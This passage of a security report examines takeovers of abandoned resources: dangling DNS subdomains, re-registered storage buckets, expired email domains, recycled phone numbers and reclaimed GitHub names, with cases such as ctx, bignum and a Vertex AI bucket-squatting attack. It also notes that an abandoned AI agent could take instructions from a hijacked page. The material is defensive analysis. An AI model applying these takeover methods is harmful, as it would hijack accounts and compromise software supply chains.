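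The links to one betting site included a referral code, so the site could pay the attackers for each page view and new account. Similar material appeared on company, university and government addresses, so the attackers seem to have collected as many reputable names as they could, with little interest in particular victims. They did not need to know what the abandoned resource had been used for. If an abandoned agent such as Tidewell's took its instructions from a page on a forgotten subdomain, the subdomain's most likely new holder would be a gambling advertiser who had never heard of the agent.

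Earlier researchers had worried more about malware and stolen logins. Schulmann's team found almost no malware, and most of the Android apps on the sites were gambling apps. Working with a threat-intelligence organisation, the team also found 83 login cookies linked to three of the taken-over subdomains on criminal markets. The cookies had leaked during the takeovers, but thieves also steal cookies by infecting visitors' computers, so the timing alone does not show how these were stolen.

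Many owners corrected their records within 15 days, but more than a third of the takeovers lasted over 65 days, and some lasted more than a year. Blocklists gave little warning, since only 135 of the domains appeared on any security company's list. The number of addresses that attackers controlled at the same time rose from late 2021 until the study ended in 2023.

### Hazy Hawk

Infoblox uses the name Hazy Hawk for an attacker that had been taking over cloud resources since at least December 2023. Portal and Burton think the name may cover several groups that use the same takeover service. Infoblox discovered the attacker after the journalist Brian Krebs told the company in February 2025 that the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) seemed to be hosting dozens of pages about pornographic videos. The CDC had abandoned a test app on Azure but kept the DNS alias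 that pointed to it, and the attacker had created an app with the same name.

People who clicked on the pages passed through a series of advertising networks, which chose a scam based on their device and location. Visitors who used a privacy service that security researchers also use got a page refusing them access. In November 2024, Hazy Hawk also took over a French government site for the Olympic Games. The authorities had removed the site but, like the museum, had left its DNS record in place.

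In April 2026 Alex Shakhov, who runs a security consultancy, found pornographic spam on subdomains of 34 US academic institutions, including Stanford and Columbia. According to EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found*, Google had indexed the pages. Shakhov blamed DNS aliases that never expire and universities that don't keep a full list of their subdomains.

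EdScoop does not identify the attacker. ThreatCluster's *Hazy Hawk Campaign Hijacks Subdomains at 34 US Universities*, a summary of Shakhov's post, and the security company Aviatrix both attribute the hijackings to Hazy Hawk. The method and the spam fit Infoblox's description of Hazy Hawk, but they would also fit other attackers. Schulmann's team had already sorted the contact details and links on taken-over sites into about 1,800 clusters, but most were too small to show whether a different group was behind each.

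The universities had reason to expect this. In 2020, Squarcina and colleagues found that 7.32% of .edu domains had at least one claimable subdomain, compared with 1.81% of .com domains. The average .edu domain in their data had about 6,000 subdomains. Harvard and MIT were among the sites they found open to takeover, and both are on Shakhov's list. The list also includes the University of California, Berkeley, which Portal and Burton had named as a Hazy Hawk victim the year before.

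### The 2026 sample

Silent Push examined 12,527 domains belonging to government bodies and companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws. It found 85,254 dangling records and narrowed these to about 16,000 subdomains worth reviewing. It could take over about 4,000 of them automatically, and another 7,000 needed further steps to determine whether a takeover was possible. About 5,000 were safe because the cloud provider had protected them. The three groups add up to 16,000, which suggests they are separate, but Silent Push's wording could also mean that the 5,000 are part of the 7,000.

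The sample concentrates on large organisations and Microsoft's cloud, so the proportion of claimable records may differ elsewhere. Silent Push sells a DNS monitoring service, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. Its forecast that losses in the drug industry could reach hundreds of billions of dollars draws on NotPetya, a 2017 malware outbreak unrelated to dangling records. The company concedes that an attacker who takes over a subdomain would need other mistakes by the organisation to reach its internal systems.

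The effort needed to find claimable names seems to have changed most. In 2025, Portal and Burton thought Hazy Hawk needed access to a large commercial database of DNS lookups and probably checked many names by hand, because each cloud company responds differently when a resource is missing. Silent Push also had a large database, but it used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 to write the scripts. Within hours, it had a program that could take over all the vulnerable names it had found.

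### Which safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is for the owner to delete the DNS record before the resource. AWS's *Threat tactic spotlight*, which was online by June 2026, also recommends waiting until other machines' stored copies of the record expire before deleting the resource. Otherwise a stranger could claim the name while some visitors' machines still follow the old alias.

AWS also warns that a working page doesn't show an alias is safe, because the alias will still lead to one after a takeover. The owner should instead compare its aliases with a list of the resources it still holds. AWS presents subdomain takeover as a customer's configuration error and recommends a monitoring service it sells, but the comparison is sound and doesn't depend on that service.

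Certificate rules help less. An owner can publish a DNS record that limits which authorities may issue certificates for its domain, and Squarcina's team and Silent Push see some value in this. Schulmann's team found that only 2% of the parent domains had such a record, and that an attacker can often get round it by opening an account with a permitted authority. Schulmann's team recommends monitoring the public logs of new certificates, which can alert an owner within hours. But only 18.2% of the taken-over addresses had valid certificates, so these alerts would probably have missed most of the takeovers.

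All these measures work only if someone still manages the domain. If a company closes with two years left on its domain registration, its aliases may remain for those two years with nobody to delete them, and only the cloud provider can prevent a takeover.

A provider can require customers to prove that they own a domain, by publishing a code it gives them in the domain's DNS records, before it accepts visitors under that name. The stranger in the museum example could not publish the code, because the museum still controls its DNS. Azure offers this kind of check, and Silent Push thinks such checks may explain why it could not claim 4,925 of the names in its sample.

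Squarcina and colleagues found flaws in the ownership checks of 17 of the 21 services they could test. At some services, a stranger could claim a subdomain of a domain that another customer had already connected. GitHub acknowledged the problem and said it was considering formal ownership checks. Shopify, which hosts online shops, paid the researchers $1,000.

Providers can also assign resource names at random, which makes it impractical for a stranger to re-create a particular one. AWS does this for CloudFront, its service for delivering web content quickly, though another customer could still receive an old name by chance. The account-specific bucket names that AWS now offers prevent takeover too, but customers can't move existing buckets to them. Requests can reach a bucket without any DNS record, as they did when dental practices' pages kept loading Tidewell's script.

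Sources disagree about whether rented servers allow subdomain takeover. AWS says that EC2, its server-rental service, is not subject to it because customers can't choose a public name there. But Portal and Burton list EC2 among the services where Hazy Hawk has taken over resources. Borgolte's group calculated that a patient attacker could do this by repeatedly requesting addresses.

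## What happened when deleted storage buckets were registered again?

Programs and web pages often fetch files directly from a bucket, at an address that contains the bucket's name. As in Tidewell's case, the name becomes available when its holder deletes the bucket. According to AWS's *General purpose buckets overview*, a name must be unique only within one partition, or group of regions. China and the US government have their own partitions, and all other customers share one. After a deletion, the old address returns an error until someone creates a new bucket with that name. Wasabi, another storage company, also lets other customers take the names of deleted buckets.

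The phone company O2 once emailed customers bills whose images came from a deleted storage bucket. According to shkspr.mobi's *responsible disclosure abandoned buckets and billing emails* (2023), anyone who registered the bucket's name again could have put a false notice about new bank details into genuine bills. The blogger who noticed the problem registered the name first and told O2.

### watchTowr's experiment

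The security company watchTowr, which had earlier bought the old domain of the .mobi WHOIS server, tried registering many deleted buckets at once. According to watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, the idea came from a dead link on an antivirus company's website, which led to an error message naming the missing bucket.

Starting in November 2024, the team spent two months searching public material, such as software and deployment instructions, for references to missing buckets. It looked only for names that seemed to have belonged to governments, Fortune 500 companies, technology and security companies, or major open-source projects. When it found a promising one, it created a bucket with that name in the ordinary way. The team created about 150 buckets for a little over $400, including the cost of storing and searching the logs.

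The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months. The requests were for software updates, unsigned programs, scripts for web pages, virtual machine images (ready-made copies of a whole computer system) and deployment templates (files that a cloud service follows to set up servers and permissions automatically). The team looked up the senders' internet addresses and found government networks in the United States (including NASA), the UK, Poland, Taiwan and other countries. Military networks, banks, universities and security companies also sent requests.

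Some of the references were many years old. A 2012 warning from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, linked to a software patch in one of the missing buckets, and the agency removed the link after watchTowr got in touch. The developers of Emscripten, a programming tool, removed another bucket from their documentation in March 2015, but requests for the Emscripten installer were still arriving more than nine years later.

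Almost 3,000 addresses also sent requests for Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021. Many of the requests came from copies of the app that were still checking for updates. An abandoned agent that fetched its instructions or tools from a bucket would probably also keep requesting them after its operator had gone.

### Whether a substituted file would run

Suppose a company's setup script installs a backup tool on every new server. The script downloads the tool from a storage bucket that the tool's maker deleted two years ago and a stranger has since re-created, so it receives the stranger's version. The secure connection doesn't reveal the change, because it confirms only that the file came from Amazon's storage service. The script will run the stranger's version unless it checks the file first.

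The script can check the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they change. If the script contains the expected hash, the stranger's file fails the check and the installation stops. This doesn't work if the script downloads the expected hash from the same bucket, because the stranger can replace both.

The script can also check a digital signature. The tool's maker signs each release with a private key, and the script verifies the signature with a matching public key already on the machine. The stranger who now controls the bucket doesn't have the private key, so they can't produce a valid signature. Signatures suit updates better than hashes because the same public key works for every future release, whereas each new file needs a new hash.

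If the script makes neither check, it runs the stranger's program with its own permissions, which for a setup script usually means full control of the server. The requests in watchTowr's logs ranged from well protected to completely unprotected:

| What machines requested | Check on the file | Likely result of a substituted file |
|---|---|---|
| Linux packages, through the installers apt and yum | Signature | The machine rejects the package |
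| Mac app updates, through a component called Sparkle | Signature on the new version, but by default none on the update notice | The machine rejects the update but may display a false notice |
| Build files for Fabric, a discontinued crash-reporting tool | Signature possible, but very rare in watchTowr's opinion | The stranger's code enters the software that the server is building |
| A program used by BOSH, which manages virtual machines | None in a public script that fetches it | The program reaches the machines that BOSH manages |
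| Deployment templates | None reported | The cloud service sets up whatever the stranger specifies in the customer's account |

A false update notice can still do harm, for example by saying that the automatic update isn't available and sending users elsewhere for a new copy. watchTowr quotes a Mac user who installed malware after HandBrake, a video converter, prompted them to download the whole program again. Attackers had tampered with one of the download servers.

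Homebrew, a tool that installs Mac software, can check each download against a stored hash. Its entry for GitUp, a popular programming tool, at one time disabled this check and pointed to a bucket that watchTowr later claimed.

Checks protect users from a stranger's file, but they don't help the original developer reach those users. Schneier (2025) points out in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* that a developer who has lost the bucket can no longer use it to send fixes to old installations. The developer often can't find out where those installations are.

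### What the requests prove

Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, compared the experiment to buying a house and receiving letters for the previous owners, according to The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*. The team did not answer the requests sent to the buckets and served no harmful files, so it couldn't learn how many of the machines would have run one.

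Some of the requests may not have come from users. watchTowr presents a request for Houseparty's Mac installer as a sign that people still download it. However, the sender identified itself as Chrome on Windows. Windows can't run Mac programs, and automatic crawlers often identify themselves as ordinary browsers. A request for a virtual machine image came from a "box verifier" at Vagrant Cloud, a service that lists such images, and may have been a check that a link still worked.

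watchTowr gives no estimate of this background traffic. It reports no comparison like the nameless servers that So and colleagues ran alongside their expired domains, so the total of 8 million says little about how many machines were at risk.

Other requests are much harder to explain as background traffic. One maker of VPN appliances, devices that let staff connect to an organisation's network from outside, had abandoned several buckets. Newly started appliances appeared to be requesting their basic configuration from one of these buckets, which would have let a stranger who registered it control the devices. The company's employees, identifiable by their account names, were trying to launch systems from a template in a deleted bucket. What seemed to be live card-processing servers at a major payment company requested an unsigned program with broad control over virtual machines.

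The team chose names linked to large organisations, so the experiment can't show how many abandoned buckets exist or how much traffic a typical one receives. watchTowr also claims that an attacker with these buckets could have outdone the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid a back door in an update to widely used network software. That comparison is speculative, because signature checks would have blocked some of the malicious replacement files and nobody knows how many of the others would have worked. There is good evidence, though, that some sensitive systems were requesting unchecked files from bucket names that anyone could have claimed.

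### AWS's response

In a statement printed in SecurityWeek's *Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms*, AWS said that its services were "operating as expected" and that customers had deleted buckets that other people's applications still used. AWS blocked anyone from re-creating the buckets watchTowr had identified, and complained that watchTowr had done the research without notifying it. watchTowr had handed almost all the buckets to AWS and returned a few to their former owners. Returning the rest would have been difficult, because the team would have had to find the right person in each organisation and verify their identity.

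AWS also pointed to two precautions. Customers can add a unique identifier to a bucket's name. Since 2020, a program can specify which account should own the bucket, and its request fails if another account does.

Harris thinks AWS should go further and refuse to register any name that a customer has used before. In TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk*, he argues that this would eliminate the problem in Amazon's storage service. He acknowledges that it would inconvenience some customers, such as those who move a bucket between accounts, but doubts that the inconvenience outweighs the risk. He also thinks the ownership check is irrelevant to the cases his team found.

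Harris is right about the ownership check for software already in use, because the check works only if the program making the request includes it, and many of these requests came from programs and scripts written years earlier. A unique identifier in the bucket name doesn't help either, because a stranger can copy the full name from a public script. AWS is right that its customers deleted the buckets, but the people at risk are mostly those who still run the old software, and they had no say in the deletion. The account-specific names described in AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) came too late for these buckets.

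### Criminal use

Criminals had already used this method in 2023. Some versions of bignum, a JavaScript package for calculating with very large numbers, fetched a ready-made program from a bucket during installation. Those versions had mostly fallen out of use when someone deleted the bucket. An unidentified attacker registered the bucket's name again and replaced the program.

Checkmarx's *Hijacking S3 Buckets* describes a replacement program that did everything the original did, so users noticed nothing. The replacement also collected passwords and details of the user's machine and sent them to the bucket. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many virus scanners, did not detect it. Because the package's own code was unchanged, checking the package without checking the program it fetched would not have helped, and an organisation that kept to an old version for safety remained exposed.

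GitLab's *Malware in pre-build binaries of bignum* (2023) lists versions 0.12.2 to 0.13.0 as affected. Neither GitLab nor the software security company Checkmarx says how many victims there were. Checkmarx had not seen such an attack before. It then found dozens of other packages open to the same attack, registered the missing buckets itself and left a notice in each.

Schulmann's team found that criminals took over many more buckets, but mainly to exploit the reputation of the web addresses that still pointed to them. Bignum remains the clearest public case of a criminal using an abandoned bucket to put malware into software. Bucket research by watchTowr (2025) and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 (2026) describes possible attacks. The lack of clearer public cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an attacker could avoid attention by sending the harmful file to only a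 few chosen targets.

Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk* examines buckets that receive data. Companies often set a cloud service to copy its activity logs into a bucket automatically. In tests on Google Cloud and AWS, Unit 42 deleted such a bucket, re-created it under another account and found that the logs then went to the new account.

An attacker would first need permission to delete the victim's bucket. Unit 42 expects the same result if the owner deletes the bucket and forgets to stop the copying, but did not demonstrate that case. Signatures and hashes don't prevent this, because whoever registers the name again only has to receive the data. Customers can block their systems from writing to buckets outside the organisation. Azure withholds a deleted name from other organisations for several days, and Google has changed how its services handle these destinations. As of June 2026,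 Unit 42 had not seen a real attacker use the technique.

### Names claimed before their owner arrives

A stranger can also claim a predictable bucket name that nobody has used yet. Unit 42 calls this bucket squatting. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, found an example in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running machine-learning models.

When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, Google's software library built the bucket's name from the customer's project ID and region. Project IDs are often public, so a stranger could work out the name. The library checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. If a stranger had created it first, the customer's model went into the stranger's bucket.

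The stranger then had about two and a half seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it. Many model files can contain code that runs when they are loaded, so a replacement could run the stranger's code when the customer deployed the model. Hadad carried out this attack in a test. It worked only if the customer had not already created the default bucket in that region.

Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. On 31 March, Google added a random value to the bucket name so that strangers could no longer predict it, and on 15 April it added a check that the bucket belonged to the customer. A random value would not have protected the names that watchTowr claimed, because those were already in public documents and code. Harris's proposal to retire used names would not have prevented the Vertex AI attack, because the attacker would have been the first to register the name.

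## Which accounts can be opened with an expired email domain or a recycled phone number?

Abandoned buckets mostly endanger the people whose machines still fetch files from them. An expired email domain or a cancelled phone number also endangers its former owner, because websites use email addresses and phone numbers to control access to accounts.

### How recovery hands over an account

The new holder of an expired domain or recycled phone number can reset the old holder's password at any website that requires only a link or code sent to the email address or phone number on file. Whoever receives that message can choose a new password without knowing the old one.

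Someone who takes over a phone number may be able to reset a mailbox's password with it, then use the mailbox to reset the password of a hosting account, and use that account to control a server. If Tidewell's founder used her company address to rent the AI agent's server, the domain's buyer could also have reset the hosting password and controlled the server directly.

Websites seldom learn that an address or number has a new holder, since neither registrars nor phone companies tell them. *Web password recovery* (2018) advises websites that text reset codes to ask the user for the phone number again and send the code only if it matches the one on file. This check catches users who changed numbers and forgot to update their accounts, but it doesn't stop a stranger who now holds the old number and enters it.

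An owner who still uses the account soon discovers that the password no longer works. If the owner no longer uses the account, any warning about the password change probably goes to the mailbox that the stranger now reads.

### Packages with expired maintainers

npm is the largest public library of JavaScript packages. Each package's public record lists its maintainers, the people who may publish new versions, with their email addresses. Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, collected the records of 1.63 million packages in June 2021 and extracted about 93,000 email domains from them.

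A bulk search at the registrar GoDaddy listed 5,346 of the domains as available. The researchers checked 50 of these individually and found that 33 were not for sale, so they checked the whole list by hand and found 2,818 domains that anyone could buy. The maintainers who used those domains controlled 8,494 packages, a little over half a per cent of npm. The packages averaged 53,000 downloads over the previous year, though a few very heavily used packages may have raised that average.

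A stranger might not have been able to open all these accounts. A maintainer may log in to npm with a different address from the one in the public record, and the account may require a second factor besides the password, such as a code from an app. The researchers sent their findings to npm's security team and asked it to check the addresses against its accounts. They also warn that the true number of expired domains could be higher, since a bulk search with so many false alarms probably missed some domains that were for sale.

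In May 2022, an attacker took over ctx, a package on PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. Its last genuine release was in December 2014, and its owner's login address was at a domain that later expired. CrowdStrike's *Detecting Poisoned Python Packages* dates the expiry to December 2016, more than five years before the attack.

Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* describes how an attacker took over the project owner's PyPI account through an expired email domain. On 10 May, someone tried to reset the owner's password, perhaps to check whether PyPI would still send email to an address on that domain. On 14 May, the attacker registered the domain, reset the password 12 minutes later and uploaded the first malicious version 26 minutes after that. The account did not use two-factor authentication.

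The malicious versions sent the environment variables of any program that used them to the attacker's server. These are settings that a computer passes to its programs, and they often include passwords and cloud keys. PyPI's administrators removed the package on 24 May, after ten days. According to PortSwigger, a security company, someone using the name SocketPuppets defended the takeover and claimed to have deleted all the data.

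The administrators estimate that the malicious versions had about 27,000 downloads, which overstates the harm. The package already had about 1,600 downloads a day, and the administrators attribute most of the increase to mirrors, which copy new releases automatically. They found only one other project that depended on ctx. Users whose settings required a specific version and hash would have rejected the attacker's files.

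Criminals have since used the method to steal money. *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains* (popey, 2026) describes a group that had been publishing fake cryptocurrency wallets in the Snap Store, a Linux app store run by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. The fake wallet asks for the phrase that restores the user's real wallet and sends it to the criminals, who then empty the real one. Canonical's filters caught some of these fake wallets when they came from new accounts.

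The group then began looking for publishers whose email domains had expired. It registered the domains, reset the publishers' Snap Store passwords and issued the fake wallet as an update to programs that people had already installed. popey, a former Canonical manager who still maintains nearly 50 programs in the store, identified two domains taken this way and thinks there are more. He gives no count of victims. Careful users lose a warning sign they relied on, because the malware now comes from a publisher with years of honest history.

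### PyPI's checks for expired domains

PyPI used to verify an email address once, when the user clicked a link at registration. It now checks repeatedly whether the address's domain is still registered. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) says if a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI marks every address at that domain as unverified and stops sending password resets to them.

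After a bulk check in April 2025, PyPI withdrew verification from more than 1,800 email addresses between early June and mid-August. This total seems to include a first batch of 1,500, in which case the daily checks found only about 30 more a week. Most of the exposure had built up in the years before the checks began.

PyPI's checks probably miss two groups of domains. The first is domains that change hands before reaching the redemption period. Registrars can auction an expired domain before that point, and PyPI says it will not detect a transfer in which the registration doesn't expire. The second is domains that lapsed and were registered by someone else before April 2025, which would have looked normal in the bulk check.

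Every PyPI account with any activity since 1 January 2024 has a second factor, so someone who takes over an expired email domain would need more than the password reset message to get in. Accounts unused since then may still have only a password, so they depend most on the domain checks.

PyPI advises users whose only address is at their own domain to add one at a large provider such as Gmail. However, Lee and Narayanan (2021) noted in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* that Yahoo and Microsoft closed inactive accounts and offered the usernames to new customers, while Google did not.

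In a more recent count, *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (Tsakpinis and Pretschner, 2026) examined 754,413 Python packages in April 2026 and found 33,169 entries on PyPI with addresses at domains that did not resolve, meaning that DNS returned no usable answer. The researchers were studying whether users can reach maintainers, so they did not check whether the domains were for sale. Some of the domains may be misspelled or badly configured. The method also misses any domain that a stranger has already re-registered and set up, because that domain resolves again.

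### Signing in with Google at a dead company

Many services let users sign in with a Google account instead of a separate password. Google confirms the login and sends the service statements about the user, called claims. The "hd" claim gives the user's company domain, and the "email" claim gives the full address. A service such as Slack may use the domain to find the company's workspace and the address to find the person's account in it.

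When Dylan Ayrey re-created employees' addresses at the start-up domain he had bought, Google sent services the same domain and email address claims for him as it had once sent for the employees. Both claims were accurate, since he controlled the domain and the address. The services wrongly treated whoever controlled the address as the person who had controlled it before.

In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey explains that many services let anyone with an address at a company's domain join its workspace and see a list of its users. A stranger who takes over the domain can then re-create those users' addresses too, so the damage can spread from one address to the whole staff. Former employees can do little about it, because they lost control of their work accounts when they left.

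Google also sends a claim called "sub", a unique identifier for the Google account. A re-created account with the same address should have a different identifier, so a service that stored the old one could detect the change. Ayrey argues that services can't rely on the identifier. He quotes an engineer at an unnamed large technology company who said that it changed in about 0.04% of Google logins, affecting hundreds of the company's users in a week.

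That is a good reason not to lock out everyone whose identifier changes, but a service could ask those few users for another proof of identity instead of ignoring the change. Some of the changes may even come from employers who deleted and re-created an account, which is what the identifier should reveal. Ayrey's statement that services can't protect themselves without Google's help therefore seems too strong, at least for existing accounts.

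He asked Google to add a permanent identifier for each user and another for each company workspace. Unlike the present identifier, the workspace identifier would show that a different organisation now held the domain, so a service could also stop a stranger from joining the old workspace as a new member.

Ayrey reported the problem on 30 September 2024. Two days later Google closed the report as "won't fix" and classed the problem as fraud and abuse, not a flaw in its login system. Google reopened the report on 19 December, ten days after a security conference accepted his talk on the subject. It paid him $1,337 and told him it was working on a fix, but would not describe it. No fix was available when he published his findings in January 2025. Google's revised guidance helps only if services follow it.

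Ayrey estimates that more than ten million accounts are exposed. He found over 100,000 failed start-ups' domains for sale and assumed that each start-up had ten employees who each used ten services. He also says that only half of start-ups use Google for email, which would cut the estimate to about five million. However, someone who bought a domain could still reach some of the excluded accounts through ordinary password resets.

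### Recycled phone numbers

US customers give up about 35 million phone numbers a year. The supply of numbers is limited, so phone companies reassign them after withholding them for at least 45 days. In 2020, Lee and Narayanan at Princeton University tested how many of the available numbers still gave access to someone else's accounts.

The researchers opened prepaid accounts at Verizon and T-Mobile and used the online forms where customers can choose a new number. At Verizon, they picked 875 of the country's 180,741 number prefixes at random and recorded every number offered, 8,603 in all. T-Mobile's form showed at most 25 numbers per area code, so they recorded the numbers it showed for all 330 area codes, 6,928 in all.

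They then separated used numbers from new ones. Phone companies receive new numbers in consecutive blocks, so a prefix with many neighbouring numbers on offer is probably new. If no two available numbers in a prefix were within ten of each other, the researchers classed them all as probably recycled. They studied all 159 such numbers from Verizon and 100 chosen at random from T-Mobile's 1,438.

For each number, the researchers began account recovery at six large websites and stopped once each site showed whether it had a matching account. They also looked the numbers up on two people-search services, which sell personal details such as names and email addresses.

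| Finding | Numbers out of 259 |
|---|---|
| Account at one or more of the six websites | 171 (66%) |
| Previous owner's details on a people-search service | 171 (66%) |
| Account at Amazon, AOL, PayPal or Yahoo | 100 (39%) |
| Account at one of the six websites, and an email address from a password breach | 100 (39%) |

The repeated totals are a coincidence. Amazon, AOL, PayPal and Yahoo get their own row because they allowed text messages to be used both for resetting a password and as the second factor, so the phone number alone could be enough to take over an account. The researchers could confirm this for only 68 of the numbers, which had accounts at Yahoo or AOL, because customers there had no safer setting to choose, while Amazon and PayPal customers could have switched to one.

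The last row describes another method, in which an attacker looks up the former owner's email address, buys a leaked password for it and receives the second-factor code on the recycled number. The researchers checked that each address had been in a breach, but they did not obtain any passwords or test whether they still worked.

The 66% applies to numbers that the researchers selected because they looked recycled, so the share among all available numbers is probably lower. Numbers with new-looking prefixes also carried risk, since 97 of the 259 sampled led to someone's details on a people-search service.

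The researchers also took over 200 recycled numbers for a week each and recorded who called or texted, without reading the messages. Nineteen numbers received sensitive messages for a former owner, and six of those received login codes. The rate of nearly 10% doesn't apply to recycled numbers in general, because the researchers chose only numbers that still had an account at one of the six websites. A longer test would probably have found more.

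### What the phone companies changed

The researchers informed the companies in October 2020. In November they found that Verizon had altered its prepaid system so that they could no longer list every available number. By December, both companies had updated their support pages to tell customers how long a number stays out of use and to remind them to update their online accounts. T-Mobile also changed its staff manuals.

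Verizon's change makes a mass search harder, and the reminders depend on customers remembering every account that uses the old number. Neither helps a company that has closed. Lee and Narayanan advise customers to "park" an unwanted number by moving it to a cheap service that keeps it registered to them, but this works only before the line is cancelled.

The FCC, the US communications regulator, has since set up a database of reassigned numbers for companies that make automated calls. Lee and Narayanan pointed out in December 2021 that websites could use it to find outdated numbers on their customers' accounts, but access requires an application and a fee for each query. They suggested giving websites special access or ending the use of login codes sent by text.

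Nobody appears to have repeated the Princeton count, so the best figures for recycled numbers are six years old. Some websites may have tightened their rules since. *Security policy audits* (2022) reported that 83 of more than 140 websites with phone-based login either used text messages as the default second factor or recommended them over safer methods.

WhatsApp identifies accounts by phone number. Axios' *WhatsApp struggles to tame reassigned phone number issues* (2023) describes a reassigned number that gave its new holder access to a stranger's account. WhatsApp called such cases extremely rare. It deletes accounts after 120 days without use, and if someone reactivates an account on a different device after 45 idle days, it removes stored data such as the profile picture. These rules don't protect a person who gives up the number but keeps using the app, because that account is never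 idle.

Finding phone numbers that have accounts is also easy. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) reports looking up about 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts by phone number. An attacker could use such a search to decide which recycled numbers are worth taking.

### Comparing the two channels

| | Expired email domain | Recycled phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $7 to $10 if nobody else wants it, thousands if the name is valuable | Under $100 for the phone plans and lookup tools in the Princeton study |
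| What it opens | Accounts of everyone with an address at the domain | Usually one person's accounts |
| Choosing a victim | Precise, if the victim's domain has lapsed | Easy to pick from the numbers on offer, harder to get a particular one |
| Second factors that fail | Codes sent to the same domain | Codes sent by text or call |
| Second factors that work | Text codes, authenticator apps, security keys | Authenticator apps, security keys, and email codes if the number can't reset the mailbox |

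T-Mobile's prepaid customers could change numbers without limit or charge in 2020, so an attacker could have gone through many numbers on one plan. An attacker has to buy each domain, but a single domain can include the email addresses of a whole company. The Princeton researchers also found that about 86% of the numbers available at Verizon in September 2020 were gone a month later, so an attacker who wanted a particular number had to notice it soon after its release.

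A determined attacker may still be able to target a particular person. Lee and Narayanan warn that an abusive former partner who learns that a victim has changed numbers can wait for the old number to become available again. Someone interested in a particular company can similarly buy its expired domain, and may find staff email addresses on the company's website or in an old staff list.

Codes sent by text stop a domain buyer, as they did when the buyer of Tidewell's domain tried to enter the code repository, but they don't stop someone who holds the phone number. Codes sent by email should stop the number's holder but not the domain buyer. However, 139 of the 259 Princeton numbers were linked to accounts at Google, Yahoo or AOL, which all provide email. If the number can be used to reset the mailbox, the attacker receives the emailed codes too.

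A second factor on the employee's old Google account doesn't prevent the Google sign-in takeover, because the stranger who acquires the domain creates a new Google account and sets up its second factor. Instead, the service itself has to require separate proof of identity.

Authenticator apps and security keys work against someone who has taken over a domain or phone number, since neither gives access to the app or key. Their weak point is account recovery. PyPI may ask a user who has lost theirs to prove their identity through accounts at other services. It warns that if those accounts use the same expired domain, a stranger who has bought it could make the recovery request look legitimate.

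## What happens when a deleted repository, package or model name is claimed by someone else?

The attacker who took over the Python package ctx first had to get into its owner's account. If an owner has deleted or renamed their account or package, a stranger may not need to break in, because the platform may let anyone claim the old name.

### Fetching by name

Developers usually list other people's code and AI models by name in a program's settings, and a tool downloads them when someone installs or rebuilds the program. On GitHub, which hosts source code, the name has two parts, the owner's account and the repository. On Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, the author's name comes before the model's. PyPI package names have only one part.

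Suppose a hospital's software fetches a model called northlab/scan-reader. The request contains the name but no record of who held it when the hospital's developers chose the model. The platform returns the files that the name's current holder has stored under it. If North Lab has deleted its account, and a stranger has registered "northlab" and uploaded a model called "scan-reader", the hospital receives the stranger's model.

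A domain becomes available if its owner fails to renew it, but the names in the studies below became available because someone deleted or renamed an account or a package. Tidewell's code repository kept its name after the company closed because nobody was left to delete it. An abandoned agent is probably more exposed through its suppliers than through its operator's own accounts, because suppliers may delete or rename theirs long after the operator has gone.

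### Deletion and renaming

After a deletion, requests for the old name fail until someone claims it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that GitHub's documentation gives a 90-day waiting period before a deleted account's name becomes available. The failures give users a chance to notice and switch to something else, although a scheduled job can fail for years if nobody reads its error messages.

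When a GitHub account is renamed, GitHub redirects requests for its old repository addresses to the new ones, so existing programs keep working. Anyone can then register the old account name. If someone does, and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect ends and the old address leads to the stranger's repository. The original owner still publishes at the new address and may never learn that some users have stopped receiving their work. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) describes this kind of takeover.

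Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect in *Supply Chain Insecurity* by creating an account, renaming it and registering the old name again, which permanently ended the redirect.

Even careful organisations leave old addresses in their instructions. Google bought the education company Socratic in 2018, and one of Socratic's repositories moved to Google's account. But Google still instructed readers to copy the code from the old Socratic account, whose name anyone could have registered. Aqua Security describes the case in *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking*. Google fixed the problem after Aqua reported it.

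### Exposed repositories on GitHub

Aqua Security took 125 million repository names from a public archive of GitHub activity in June 2019 and sampled 1% of them. It counted a repository as exposed if its address redirected elsewhere and the old account name no longer existed. Of the 1.25 million names sampled, 36,983 (about 3%) were exposed. The same rate across all of GitHub, which has more than 300 million repositories, would mean millions of exposed repositories.

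That figure overstates the danger, since an exposed repository matters only if someone still uses the old address. Aqua also ignored GitHub's policy of retiring the names of some popular repositories, because researchers had repeatedly found ways around it. SecurityWeek reported one such bypass, which GitHub has since fixed. But Aqua did show that takeovers can reach real users. It claimed several old names connected with popular organisations and published a test program under them that reported where it was running. The program ran a few times on systems linked to large companies.

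Schmidt's team studied CocoaPods, which iPhone developers use to add libraries of ready-made code to their apps. CocoaPods keeps a central list of libraries, but most of the libraries are on GitHub. The list pointed to 83,632 GitHub repositories, and 5,056 of them (6%) were under account names that no longer existed.

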